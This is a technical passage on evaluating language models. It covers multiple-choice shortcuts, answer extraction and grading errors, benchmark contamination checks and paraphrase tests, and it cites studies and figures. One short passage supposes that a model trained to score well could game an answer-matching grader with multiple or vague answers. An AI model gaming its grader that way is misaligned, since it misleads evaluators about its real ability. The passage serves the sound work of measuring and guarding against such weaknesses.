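Prompting a model with only the answer options reveals just some of the clues they contain about the right answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick right answers from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. With prompting alone, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and they seem to differ from the right answers in ways a classifier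 can learn. The results show that the clues exist, but a model that also sees the question may not rely on them.

### Which clues matter

A high choice-only score may overstate the problem, according to *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's example, the options include styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could take a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also notice that the other things don't break down, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question.

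BenchMarker is a tool that tries to determine whether models that answer a multiple-choice item correctly without seeing the question have inferred what the question was. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer from the options alone and then guess the question. The tool flags an item only when the models answer correctly and their guess doesn't match the real question. Checking the guess makes a large difference on some tests. On TruthfulQA, it cuts the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%.

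It may also cut too much. A model that had seen an item in training could reconstruct its question from the options as easily as one that inferred the question by reasoning, and BenchMarker found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. The low figure is therefore safest to rely on when the models are unlikely to have seen the test.

The tool also checks each item against 19 rules that educators use when writing exams. Some rules prevent giveaways. If a question ends in "an" and only one option starts with a vowel, a test-taker can pick the answer from grammar alone. An implausible wrong option also makes guessing easier. Other rules prevent sources of confusion, such as vague wording or a second correct option.

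The researchers ran the tool on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. In seven of them, over 90% of items broke at least two rules, and every HellaSwag item did. Benchmarks built from real student exams had far fewer flaws. Ten models averaged 75% on items with two or more flaws and 83% on the others, so the flaws seem to lower scores more than they raise them, unless the flawed items were also harder for some other reason. Removing the flawed items moved some models two places in the ranking, but removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking.

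These counts are rough because models did the checking. The best single model agreed with a human annotator on 82% of the writing-rule labels, but a program that never reported a flaw would have agreed on 74%.

Repairing a benchmark can introduce new flaws. BenchMarker estimated that the share of items with more than one right answer rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer key lists "zero", but "does not change", a machine-written option marked wrong, is also correct. GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up selection from HellaSwag, has fewer items with several right answers but more in which the question and options don't fit together grammatically. It is also easier to answer blind. The classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

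### Finding the choice in the text

When the tested model writes its choice, the evaluator needs an extractor, which is a rule or a model that identifies the chosen option in the response. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared several extractors with human readers. The traditional extractors look for a pattern such as "Answer: B" or take the letter with the highest probability as the first token of the response. They often underestimated models' performance. For example, a response that opens with "Let's look at each option" doesn't have an option letter as its first token.

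Language models used as extractors handle free text better but make other mistakes. Molfese and colleagues found that these extractors can miss a contradiction, such as when the reasoning supports one option but the last line names another. The extractors also sometimes solve the question themselves and report their own answer instead of the evaluated model's. Requiring the evaluated model to reply in a fixed format makes extraction easier, but it leaves less room for the reasoning that helps the model find the answer.

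The cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues shows how large extraction errors can be. On RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, a model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole response had to equal the right letter and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match, because it usually gave the letter first and then kept writing. The same benchmark cut off Qwen3.6's answers at the first line break.

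Another benchmark, SecEval, allowed five tokens per answer, but the service running GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The grader then searched the error messages for answer letters, and accidental matches gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With the limit raised to 16, it scored 81.4%.

Scores also depend on how the scoring program handles answers it can't parse. One task asked models to name the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability, and its scoring program ignored any response it couldn't parse. It could parse only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, and both were right, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Counting the unparsed responses as wrong would have given it 0.2%. With a corrected pipeline, it scored 70.9%.

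### Option probabilities against written choices

The audit also compared log-likelihood scoring with written choices on the same questions. These are the results on RedSage-Bench for the eight models whose token probabilities the researchers could read, with the line-break cutoff removed and a pattern-matching rule as the extractor:

| Model | Option probabilities | Written choices | Difference |
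|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 45.7% | −40.9 |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% | +26.7 |
| Primus-Merged | 73.8% | 79.0% | +5.2 |
| Foundation-Sec | 74.4% | 78.2% | +3.8 |
| Primus-Nemotron | 84.1% | 85.9% | +1.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 26.7% | 25.5% | −1.2 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 84.2% | 85.3% | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.3 | 84.8% | 85.1% | +0.3 |

The median difference was 2.8 points, so the choice of method hardly affected the scores of most of these models. On a second benchmark, with only 100 questions, the median difference was 5.5 points and the largest was 23. Neither method consistently gives higher scores, since Gemma-4 scored much lower with written answers and Qwen3.6 scored higher.

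Most of Gemma-4's drop in score probably came from the format of its answers. When Berriche and colleagues standardized the prompts and settings and had GPT-5.4 read the responses, every model in the audit scored at least 75.1% on this benchmark. That includes GPT-OSS, whose two scores in the table are close to each other but both about 50 points too low. Two methods can produce similar scores because both fail on the same model, so similar scores are weak evidence that either method works.

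### Grading an answer written without options

When a question has no options, the grader has to recognize a right answer however the model words it. If the reference answer to the spoon question is "conduction", for example, the grader should also accept "it passes through the metal from particle to particle".

Exact match compares the two strings, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation, and marks this answer wrong. It suits names and dates, though "USA" and "United States" don't match unless the key lists both. Rule-based equivalence converts both answers to a standard form before comparing them, so 0.5 matches 1/2. It works well in mathematics, but no such rules exist for explanations of heat transfer.

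A free judge is a language model that reads the question and the response and decides whether the response is correct. It can accept any wording, but it has to be able to answer the question itself. In answer matching, the grading model also gets the reference answer and only decides whether the response means the same thing in the context of the question. A model that can't answer physics questions might still recognize that the spoon answer describes conduction.

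Chandak and colleagues measured how well these methods agree with correct grading. Plain percentage agreement can mislead here, because if 70% of a model's answers are right, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time. They used Scott's π instead, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

π = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Pe = ((p + q)/2)² + (1 − (p + q)/2)²

Po is the observed agreement, p is the share of answers that are actually correct, and q is the share that the grader marks as correct. For the grader that accepts everything, p is 0.7 and q is 1, so Pe is 0.745 and π is about −0.18, compared with 1 for a perfect grader.

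Their first test used the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, where a rule-based checker could supply the true grades. The model taking the test was Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Free judging by DeepSeek v3 | 0.72 |
| Model labels each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
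| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion parameters, did much worse at judging answers without the reference answer than a 1.7-billion-parameter model did with it. In 85% of the errors in multiple-choice scoring, a model received credit for a problem it couldn't solve on its own. Cloze scoring did worst, probably because it leaves no room to work through a problem before answering.

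The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often credited different problems. Comparing only the totals would miss this disagreement.

Two of the researchers hand-graded four models' responses to questions with answers in ordinary language. They graded 800 responses to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions. They kept only questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single right answer. On these questions, small Qwen3 models came close to the humans as graders, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Free judges did worse, and over 80% of the strongest ones' errors were wrong answers they accepted.

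This comparison somewhat favors answer matching. The human graders also compared each response with the reference, so a judge working without the reference would have been counted as mistaken when it correctly rejected a faulty reference answer. The cybersecurity audit found 238 wrong keys, so such faults do occur. Agreement with the graders shows that a model can match responses to references, but someone still has to check that the references are correct.

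### What happens to the rankings

Multiple choice overstates some models' ability more than others', so it can rank them in the wrong order. Chandak and colleagues ranked models on the same filtered questions with and without options, and found statistically significant changes in rank. When models had to write their answers, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise, perhaps because their developers had trained them mainly to write answers for users.

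Scores also dropped, including by more than 20% on GPQA Diamond, where the best model in the comparison reached only 60%. A benchmark that looks nearly solved as multiple choice may therefore still separate models when they have to write their own answers. The rankings barely changed when a different model did the matching.

### Earlier claims that models are brittle

The grading method also affects how sensitive to wording a model appears. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. The templates differed in their instructions, how they asked for the answer, and whether they labeled options with letters or numbers. For each model, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of its accuracy across the templates.

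On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Gemma-2 wrote its answers and another model judged them, the standard deviation was 0.005. The judge saw the reference answer, so this was answer matching in the sense used above. (The paper also gives an accuracy range of 0.17 under the judge, which must be an error, since 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 can't differ by more than about 0.025.)

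The models' rankings also became more stable across templates. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings from each pair of templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order.

That comparison changes both the grader and whether the models write their answers. On two of the other benchmarks, the models write answers in both conditions and only the grader changes. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the usual grader counts the words that the response and the reference share. Replacing it with a model judge raised the correlation from 0.40 or 0.59 (the paper gives both figures) to 0.87. On MATH, the usual grader already recognizes equivalent expressions, and the correlation was 0.96 with either grader. A rigid grader can therefore make models appear brittle, and a grader with careful rules can avoid this as well as a model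 judge can.

Some earlier reports of brittle models therefore reflected the scoring method as much as the models. But Hua and colleagues changed only the template around each question. They did not test changes to the question itself, such as replacing "devoted" with "dedicated".

Even with fixed questions and stable averages, verdicts on individual questions can change with the template. Human annotators graded 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and the verdict stayed the same for 73% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, it stayed the same for only 52%, and the correlation between rankings of the four open models reached only 0.50 with the model judge. Hard questions, which a model may answer partly by guessing, still get different verdicts under different templates.

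### The case against written answers

Written answers cost more than reading option probabilities, but if the model writes a response in either case, leaving out the options can save money. Chandak and colleagues found that models wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions, because they often solved the problem first, found that their answer wasn't among the options, and started again. Across 17 models, answer matching with DeepSeek v3 cost no more than multiple choice, and with Llama 4 Scout as the matcher it could cost less.

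Ambiguous questions are a more serious obstacle. Many multiple-choice questions depend on their options to show what sort of answer is expected, and "Which of the following is correct?" means nothing without them. Removing such questions cut the datasets by more than half. In MMLU-Pro, law, history and psychology lost a large share of their questions, while subjects with numerical answers kept more of theirs, so the remaining questions cover a different mix of knowledge from the original test. Some questions have several right answers, and grading against a single reference answer penalizes a model for giving one of the others.

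Judges can also be biased. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as their judge while also testing it, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the stored responses again. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored 0.22 points higher when it judged itself, the largest difference for any model but too small to change its rank. Most of the questions were multiple choice, which left the judge little to interpret. On 120 responses the researchers selected for difficulty, the judge was right 94.2% of the time. Its errors included crediting an answer the model had never committed to.

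A model trained to score well might learn to exploit the matcher by giving several answers at once or a vague answer that fits many references. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that excels only under the matcher. The matching model also has to be good enough. As a matcher, Llama 2 7B Chat, from 2023, agreed with human graders only about as well as multiple choice did.

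A written test can also miss knowledge that a model would show if given answer options. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's trouble with reversed questions disappeared when the questions were multiple choice. The easier format is informative too when partial knowledge matters, such as when evaluators are worried about what a model could help someone work out.

The choice of format therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to find out:

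| Purpose or material | Format | Grader | Check to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a small or unfinished model through training | Cloze scoring | Option probabilities | Compare with written answers at intervals |
| Finding out whether a model recognizes a fact | Options shown, model reasons and then writes its choice | Extractor, with unreadable answers counted and reported | Choice-only test; options in several orders |
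| Finding out whether a model can produce a fact | Question only | Answer matching | Human grading of a sample; a check of the key |
| Numbers and formulas | Question only | Rule-based equivalence | Read a sample of the rejected answers |
| Questions with several right answers | Question only | Answer matching against a list of accepted answers | Look for right answers missing from the list |
| Long answers with no single reference | Question only | Model judge with written criteria | Second judge; human grading of hard cases |
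| Questions that make no sense without their options | Options shown, or a rewritten question | Extractor | Look for a second right option |

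## Checking whether the questions were in the training data

A model that trained on a question and its answer can do well whether the test is multiple choice or asks for a written answer, so neither format protects against contamination. The most direct check is to search the training data for the test items. Few developers publish that data, so evaluators often have to infer what a model was trained on from its behavior.

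### Searching for the same words

The simplest search looks for stretches of text that a test item shares with the training data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, made 46 terabytes of text searchable and looked in it for questions from 24 benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping 50-character strings, starting one at every word, and calculated

η = strings found in the corpus / all strings in the question

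A question counted as clean if η was below 20% and as dirty if it was at least 80%. In DCLM-baseline, a corpus of filtered web text, 27.7% of the sampled MMLU questions and 32.6% of those from ARC-Challenge were dirty, but none from HellaSwag were. The rate depends on the corpus. In a web crawl from early 2025, only 13.5% of the MMLU questions were dirty.

A dirty question can appear in the crawl without its answer. A language model sorted the dirty questions from the 2025 crawl and found the answer in the benchmark's format for 58% of them, but no answer at all for 30.2%. About 3% were coincidences, like "Where do you buy vegetables?", which can turn up in an unrelated conversation.

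The search also misses a lot, because changing one word breaks every string that contains it. Developers still rely on this kind of matching to remove test items from their training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues reviewed nine model releases in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) and found that every method the developers named compared words or characters. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic check but doesn't describe it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain after such filtering, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data.

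### Searching for the same meaning

Evaluators use embeddings to find semantic duplicates, which are training texts that teach what a test item asks but share little of its wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Evaluators embed the test items and the training texts, retrieve the closest pairs, and have a language model judge whether the two texts in each pair ask for the same thing.

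Judging is expensive, so most methods judge only some pairs. *TRACER* (2026), a tool for programming benchmarks, accepts the most similar pairs, rejects the least similar, and sends only the rest to the judge. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of small models, searched the pretraining data only for shared word sequences. It used embeddings to search the fine-tuning data, and a model and then people checked every pair with a similarity above 0.8.

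Spiesberger and colleagues searched more widely. They used Olmo 3, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. They embedded all of its fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. The test problems came from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks for beginners, and CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. For each test problem, a Gemini model judged 100 close matches from each of five training datasets. A pair counted as a duplicate if learning to solve the training problem would be enough to solve the test problem.

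The researchers found duplicates for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. They consider these figures lower bounds because they searched so little of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. But the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of some kinds of non-duplicate, and these errors add up over many candidates. If a judge wrongly accepted 5% of unrelated pairs, it would find at least one "duplicate" among 100 of them 99% of the time. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of these errors. The errors also matter less for the MBPP result because the single closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of the problems. For CodeForces the share was 28.4%, so the 75.9% figure depends more on the judge's accuracy.

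Standard decontamination methods caught few of the duplicates. The best one, the search for shared 50-character strings used for GPT-4, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the methods together caught 10.9% and 0.6%. This was a hard test because the Olmo team had already filtered the data, which probably removed the easiest matches. Filtering can also miss exact copies. At least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, appeared word for word in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

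These duplicates may not all count as contamination. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements but the same algorithm. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of neighboring numbers in a list. A student who learned the second problem from a textbook and saw that its solution also solves the first would get credit for understanding. The search shows that little in these tests is new to the model, which is a weaker finding than that the tests themselves were in its training data.

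### Gains that stay within one test

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how duplicates affect scores. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for training. For each benchmark, the researchers also chose a related benchmark as a control, on which scores should improve if the model had gained a wider skill.

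| Test and training items | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR, same plots retold | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3% → 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
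| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, scores on both halves rose by about 20 points while the control stayed flat. The model got better at MuSR mysteries, including ones it had not trained on, which the researchers call shallow generalization. Memorization alone would have raised scores only on the seen half, while a general improvement in detective reasoning should have raised the control as well.

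A program generates the MuSR stories from logic trees that set out facts such as each suspect's means and motive. Fine-tuning on retold stories from the seen half therefore gives the model practice with the format of the unseen half, and the gain there may come from that practice rather than from anything specific to duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tried to rule this out by fine-tuning on the most similar training texts that weren't duplicates, which barely changed the score. But Olmo 3's training data contained nothing like a MuSR mystery, so those texts didn't give the model that practice. Training on mysteries with entirely new plots would have been a better comparison.

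The claim that the wider skill did not improve depends on the controls, which the researchers admit are weak. MuSR's control, a set of detective stories called TrueDetective, was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, against 24% for guessing. A model can improve considerably and still fail a test that hard. ZebraLogic's control was ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. Only MBPP's control, a programming benchmark called HumanEval, tested a closely related skill at a suitable difficulty, and semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points. The experiments therefore show that gains can extend to unseen items, but not that the wider skill stayed the same. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control from the same field on which the model scores well above chance.

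They also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for MBPP were real duplicates, which suggests that 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate a given problem. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and again with 500 of them replaced by four duplicates for each of 125 MuSR stories. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen stories. Calling this rate natural is a stretch, since it comes from beginner programming tasks and Olmo 3's data contained no duplicates of MuSR. Olmo 3 also showed no gain after five passes, and part of its later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

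### Checks that don't need the training data

When a developer keeps the training data secret, an evaluator can search the web for the test questions instead. Balepur and colleagues did this for BenchMarker, assuming that at least one model has probably trained on any item that is online. A search engine also returns near matches, which an exact search misses. But it can't show whether a particular model trained on the pages it finds.

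Other checks use the probabilities that a model assigns to the benchmark's text. Min-K% Prob, which *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) describes, averages the log-probabilities of an item's least probable tokens. If even these tokens are fairly probable, the model may have been trained on the item. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) introduced a statistical test based on the order of the items. A model that wasn't trained on a benchmark file should not assign a higher probability to its published order than to a shuffled one. The test found little evidence of strong contamination in four public models, but it can't detect items that entered the training data one at a time or in a different order.

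Both methods need token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs only the model's written output. They hid one wrong option of a multiple-choice question and asked the model to fill it in. There are many possible wrong answers, so reproducing the exact one suggests the model has seen the question. On MMLU, ChatGPT reproduced the hidden option for 52% of the questions and GPT-4 for 57%, while Llama 2 13B never did.

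Deng and colleagues removed items whose options resembled each other or were simple, such as yes and no, but some of the remaining options were still guessable. In one question, about which of four actors is not a nonstate threat to the United States, the hidden option was "Drug traffickers". A well-informed model could produce that without having seen the question. They also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the MMLU test questions, which raised its success rate to nearly 100%. This shows that the test can detect heavy contamination, but not that every model with a high rate is contaminated. The test can also miss contamination, because several open models did not follow the instructions and gave the correct answer instead of the hidden wrong one. Deng and colleagues consider the method less reliable than searching the training data.

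A variant hides a word in the question, and that word is even easier to guess. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, hid words in two-sentence items, and Qwen3.8-27B recovered 43–70% of the hidden words. The rate fell to 23–35% when they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, because much of the apparent memory had been copying from the visible text.

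Evaluators can estimate how much of a model's success comes from guessing by running the same test on questions the model can't have seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) did this with newly generated questions on machine learning and finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all recovered hidden options much less often on these questions than on older public benchmarks. The difference between the two rates is better evidence of contamination than either rate alone, provided the new questions are about as easy to guess as the old ones.

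### An audit of MMLU

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, combined a web search, a rewording test and a masked-completion test. They concluded that a substantial part of six models' performance on MMLU comes from recognizing memorized content.

For the web search, they took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in total. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five search results and the correct answer did too. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. The overall figure is plausible, but nine questions are too few to say much about a subject. The 66.7% rate for philosophy means six questions out of nine, which would be unsurprising for a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 88%. Reddy and Karmakar also estimated that contamination adds 5.4 points to accuracy in science and mathematics.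 They did not compare scores on flagged and unflagged questions to get this number. They multiplied the accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor:

0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4 = 0.054

For the rewording test, GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions from six subjects, once as a paraphrase and once with key names replaced by descriptions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the descriptions. The descriptions could lower accuracy even without memorization, because the model must first work out who or what the question is about. The paper doesn't describe any check that the rewritten questions kept their answers. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals. The average drop for the descriptions is also inconsistent, at 7.0 points in the breakdown by model and 11.5 in the breakdown by subject.

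In the audit's masked-completion test, models "recognized" an average of 72.5% of the 513 questions. A question counted as recognized if the model either reproduced at least half the words of a hidden wrong option or filled in one hidden word of the question. Models recovered the exact option only 14.2% of the time and the exact word 47.4% of the time. Reddy and Karmakar compared the word results with picking at random from the whole vocabulary, which would succeed about 0.002% of the time. Any language model would beat that on an ordinary sentence. The audit included no unseen questions, so it didn't measure how often models can fill in the hidden word of a question they haven't seen.

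DeepSeek-R1's results probably reflect a technical fault. It scored 29.2% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.7%. In the masked-completion test, it never reproduced a hidden option or word exactly but had the highest rate of partial matches (76.6%). Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as "distributed memorization", in which a model stores a test's content without its wording. A simpler explanation is that their program graded the model's reasoning text instead of its final answer. A long passage of reasoning would rarely match an answer exactly but would often share words with it.

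The audit's three experiments are meant to support each other by ranking the subject areas in the same order, but only two of them agree. The web search and the masked-completion test both rank science and mathematics as the most contaminated. In the rewording test, the largest drops were in law and ethics, and mathematics had one of the smallest. The paper says that law and ethics were among the most contaminated subjects in the web search, but the two subjects used in the rewording test, professional law and moral scenarios, are not in its list of the top 15. The audit shows that a noticeable share of MMLU is online with its answers, but its 72.5% figure is not an estimate of how much of MMLU the models have memorized.

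### Familiar word sequences

A model can also benefit from familiar wording without having seen the item. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, studied this with four small open models whose pretraining data is public. They counted how often each seven-token sequence in a test item occurs in that data and gave it a score from 1 (rare) to 10 (common). An item's popularity is the average over its sequences. For questions with two options, they compared the options:

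relative popularity = (popularity of right option − popularity of wrong option) / popularity of right option

If the right option scores 6 and the wrong one scores 3, the relative popularity is 0.5. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, differed by up to 20% between items with high and low relative popularity. The difference was small on grammar tests.

The researchers then replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms, which are usually rarer. Accuracy fell by 16–28% of its original value on PIQA and two other tests of meaning and common sense, and by 7–16% on the grammar tests. OLMo 7B, for example, dropped from 79.2% to 64.6% on PIQA. The synonyms came from a dictionary database, and a small Llama model classified about 95% of a sample of sentences as having kept their meaning. Some of the drop may still come from damaged sentences. For example, "dine" is a near-synonym of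 "eat" but can't replace it in "eat a sandwich".

Common measures of memorization did not explain which answers were right. Ruzzetti and colleagues gave the models the first half of each item and checked whether they could complete it word for word. They also measured the probability the models assigned to the whole item. A classifier using these measures predicted which answers were correct about as well as one that always guessed "correct". A model can therefore depend on familiar phrases even when tests for memorized items detect none.

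### Why exposure is not memorization

Finding an item in the training data shows only that the model could have memorized it. The text may have appeared just once among trillions of words, or without the answer. Even a model that has memorized the text may be unable to use it to answer a question, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with models trained on one biography per person.

Comparing scores on contaminated and clean items doesn't show whether a model relied on memorized wording either. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that models don't always do better on the contaminated items. When they do, this may be because widely copied questions tend to be about well-known facts, which are easier anyway.

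Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for a different sign of memorization. In their items, a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. They removed or shuffled words, expecting a model that had memorized an item to recognize what remained. Across 80 comparisons on four open models, these changes affected items with text in the training data about as much as the others. Only seven comparisons showed a clear difference, and these went in both directions. The search of the training data mostly found the first sentence of an item, which often came from Wikipedia, and rarely the second, which the benchmark's writers had added. The result is therefore better evidence about exposure to source texts than about exposure to complete items.

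### New and private questions

Writing new questions avoids exact copies for a while. Xu and colleagues searched for the 30 competition mathematics problems in AIME-2024. None were dirty in the two older corpora, but three were dirty in the early 2025 crawl. Keeping questions private protects them for longer, but testing a commercial model over the internet still means sending them to the company that runs it.

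Neither approach removes semantic duplicates. One MBPP task asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and programmers had surely published such functions before anyone wrote the benchmark. Even a newly written question about a common algorithm or a textbook fact has the same problem.

New questions can also repeat the flaws of old ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 items that no model had seen before, based on Wikipedia text from after September 1, 2026. Some imitated MNLI, an older benchmark where words such as "not" often give away the answer, and others avoided such cues. After the researchers removed all the nouns, eight models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style items and 37–57% on the items without cues.

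## Rewording the questions while keeping their meaning

An evaluator can reword existing questions instead of writing new ones. A paraphrase test compares a model's results on the original and reworded versions of each question. A model that answers from a stored copy of the question should do worse when the wording changes, while one that has learned the fact should do about as well. But a lower score doesn't prove memorization, because rewording can also make a question harder or invalid.

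### Writing and checking the rewordings

Evaluators usually have a language model write the rewordings. Using more than one writer is safer, since a model may do better on questions it reworded itself.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, measured how much the results of a rewording test depend on the models that run it. One model reworded problems from three benchmarks, a second discarded any rewording that changed the answer, and a third graded the responses of eight open models. On average, for 45.9% of the problems, an open model solved the original wording but failed at least one rewording. When other models did the rewording, checking and grading, the figure was 34.0% to 36.2%. Replacing only the rewording model changed the figure by 1.7 points, while replacing the checking and grading models together changed it by 9.7.

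*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what should stay the same across wordings: the task, the benchmark content inserted into the prompt, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. If any of these changes, the test no longer isolates the effect of wording.

Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases more strictly than most. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a filter removed those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether both versions asked for exactly the same information, and a smaller model checked that each version implied the other. People reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92–98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

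A rewording can pass such checks and still be harder or easier than the original. One of Thakur and colleagues' problems gives the thickness of some books and asks for the total. A rewording breaks it into smaller questions, starting with how much thinner the third book is than the second. The part of this version printed in the paper contains no measurements. If the full version has none either, the model Phi-4 correctly replied that it had too little information. This type of rewording had the largest effect, with 48.9% of previously correct answers becoming wrong. Another rewording makes a problem about buying fruit easier by spelling out the formula for the total.

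Someone who knows the subject should read a sample of the rewordings to check that each one has the same answer as the original, includes all the necessary information, doesn't hint at the answer, and isn't noticeably harder for a student.

Testing one rewording per question finds only some of the unstable answers. Thakur and colleagues used about 13 rewordings per problem and found that the verdict changed at least once on 67.2% of problems. A single rewording found 30% of these cases, five found 74% and ten found 93%. But each extra rewording also adds another chance of a random error. A model with an independent 5% chance of error on each of 20 rewordings would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

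### Repeating the original wording

Models that sample their answers can respond differently to an identical prompt, so the evaluator also has to repeat the original wording and count how many answers change. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, ran each model three times on each benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. But on a test with only 100 questions, the standard deviation between runs averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2.

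Thakur et al. and Faghih et al. turned sampling off, so the model always picks its most probable next token. Repeating a prompt then usually gives the same answer, which makes the model's answers look more stable than they are. If two answers are almost equally probable, any change to the prompt can change which one the model picks. In Thakur et al.'s experiment, changing only the whitespace made 11.7% of correct answers wrong. That rate is a fairer baseline than zero for judging their other rewordings.

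### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in their original wording and in one rewording:

| | Right in rewording | Wrong in rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in original | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Wrong in original | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. To see whether chance could explain the drop, the evaluator can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 84 items with the same verdict in both wordings. If the rewording made no difference on average, each of the other 16 items would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The exact test calculates how often 16 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4:

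p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 2^16 ≈ 0.077

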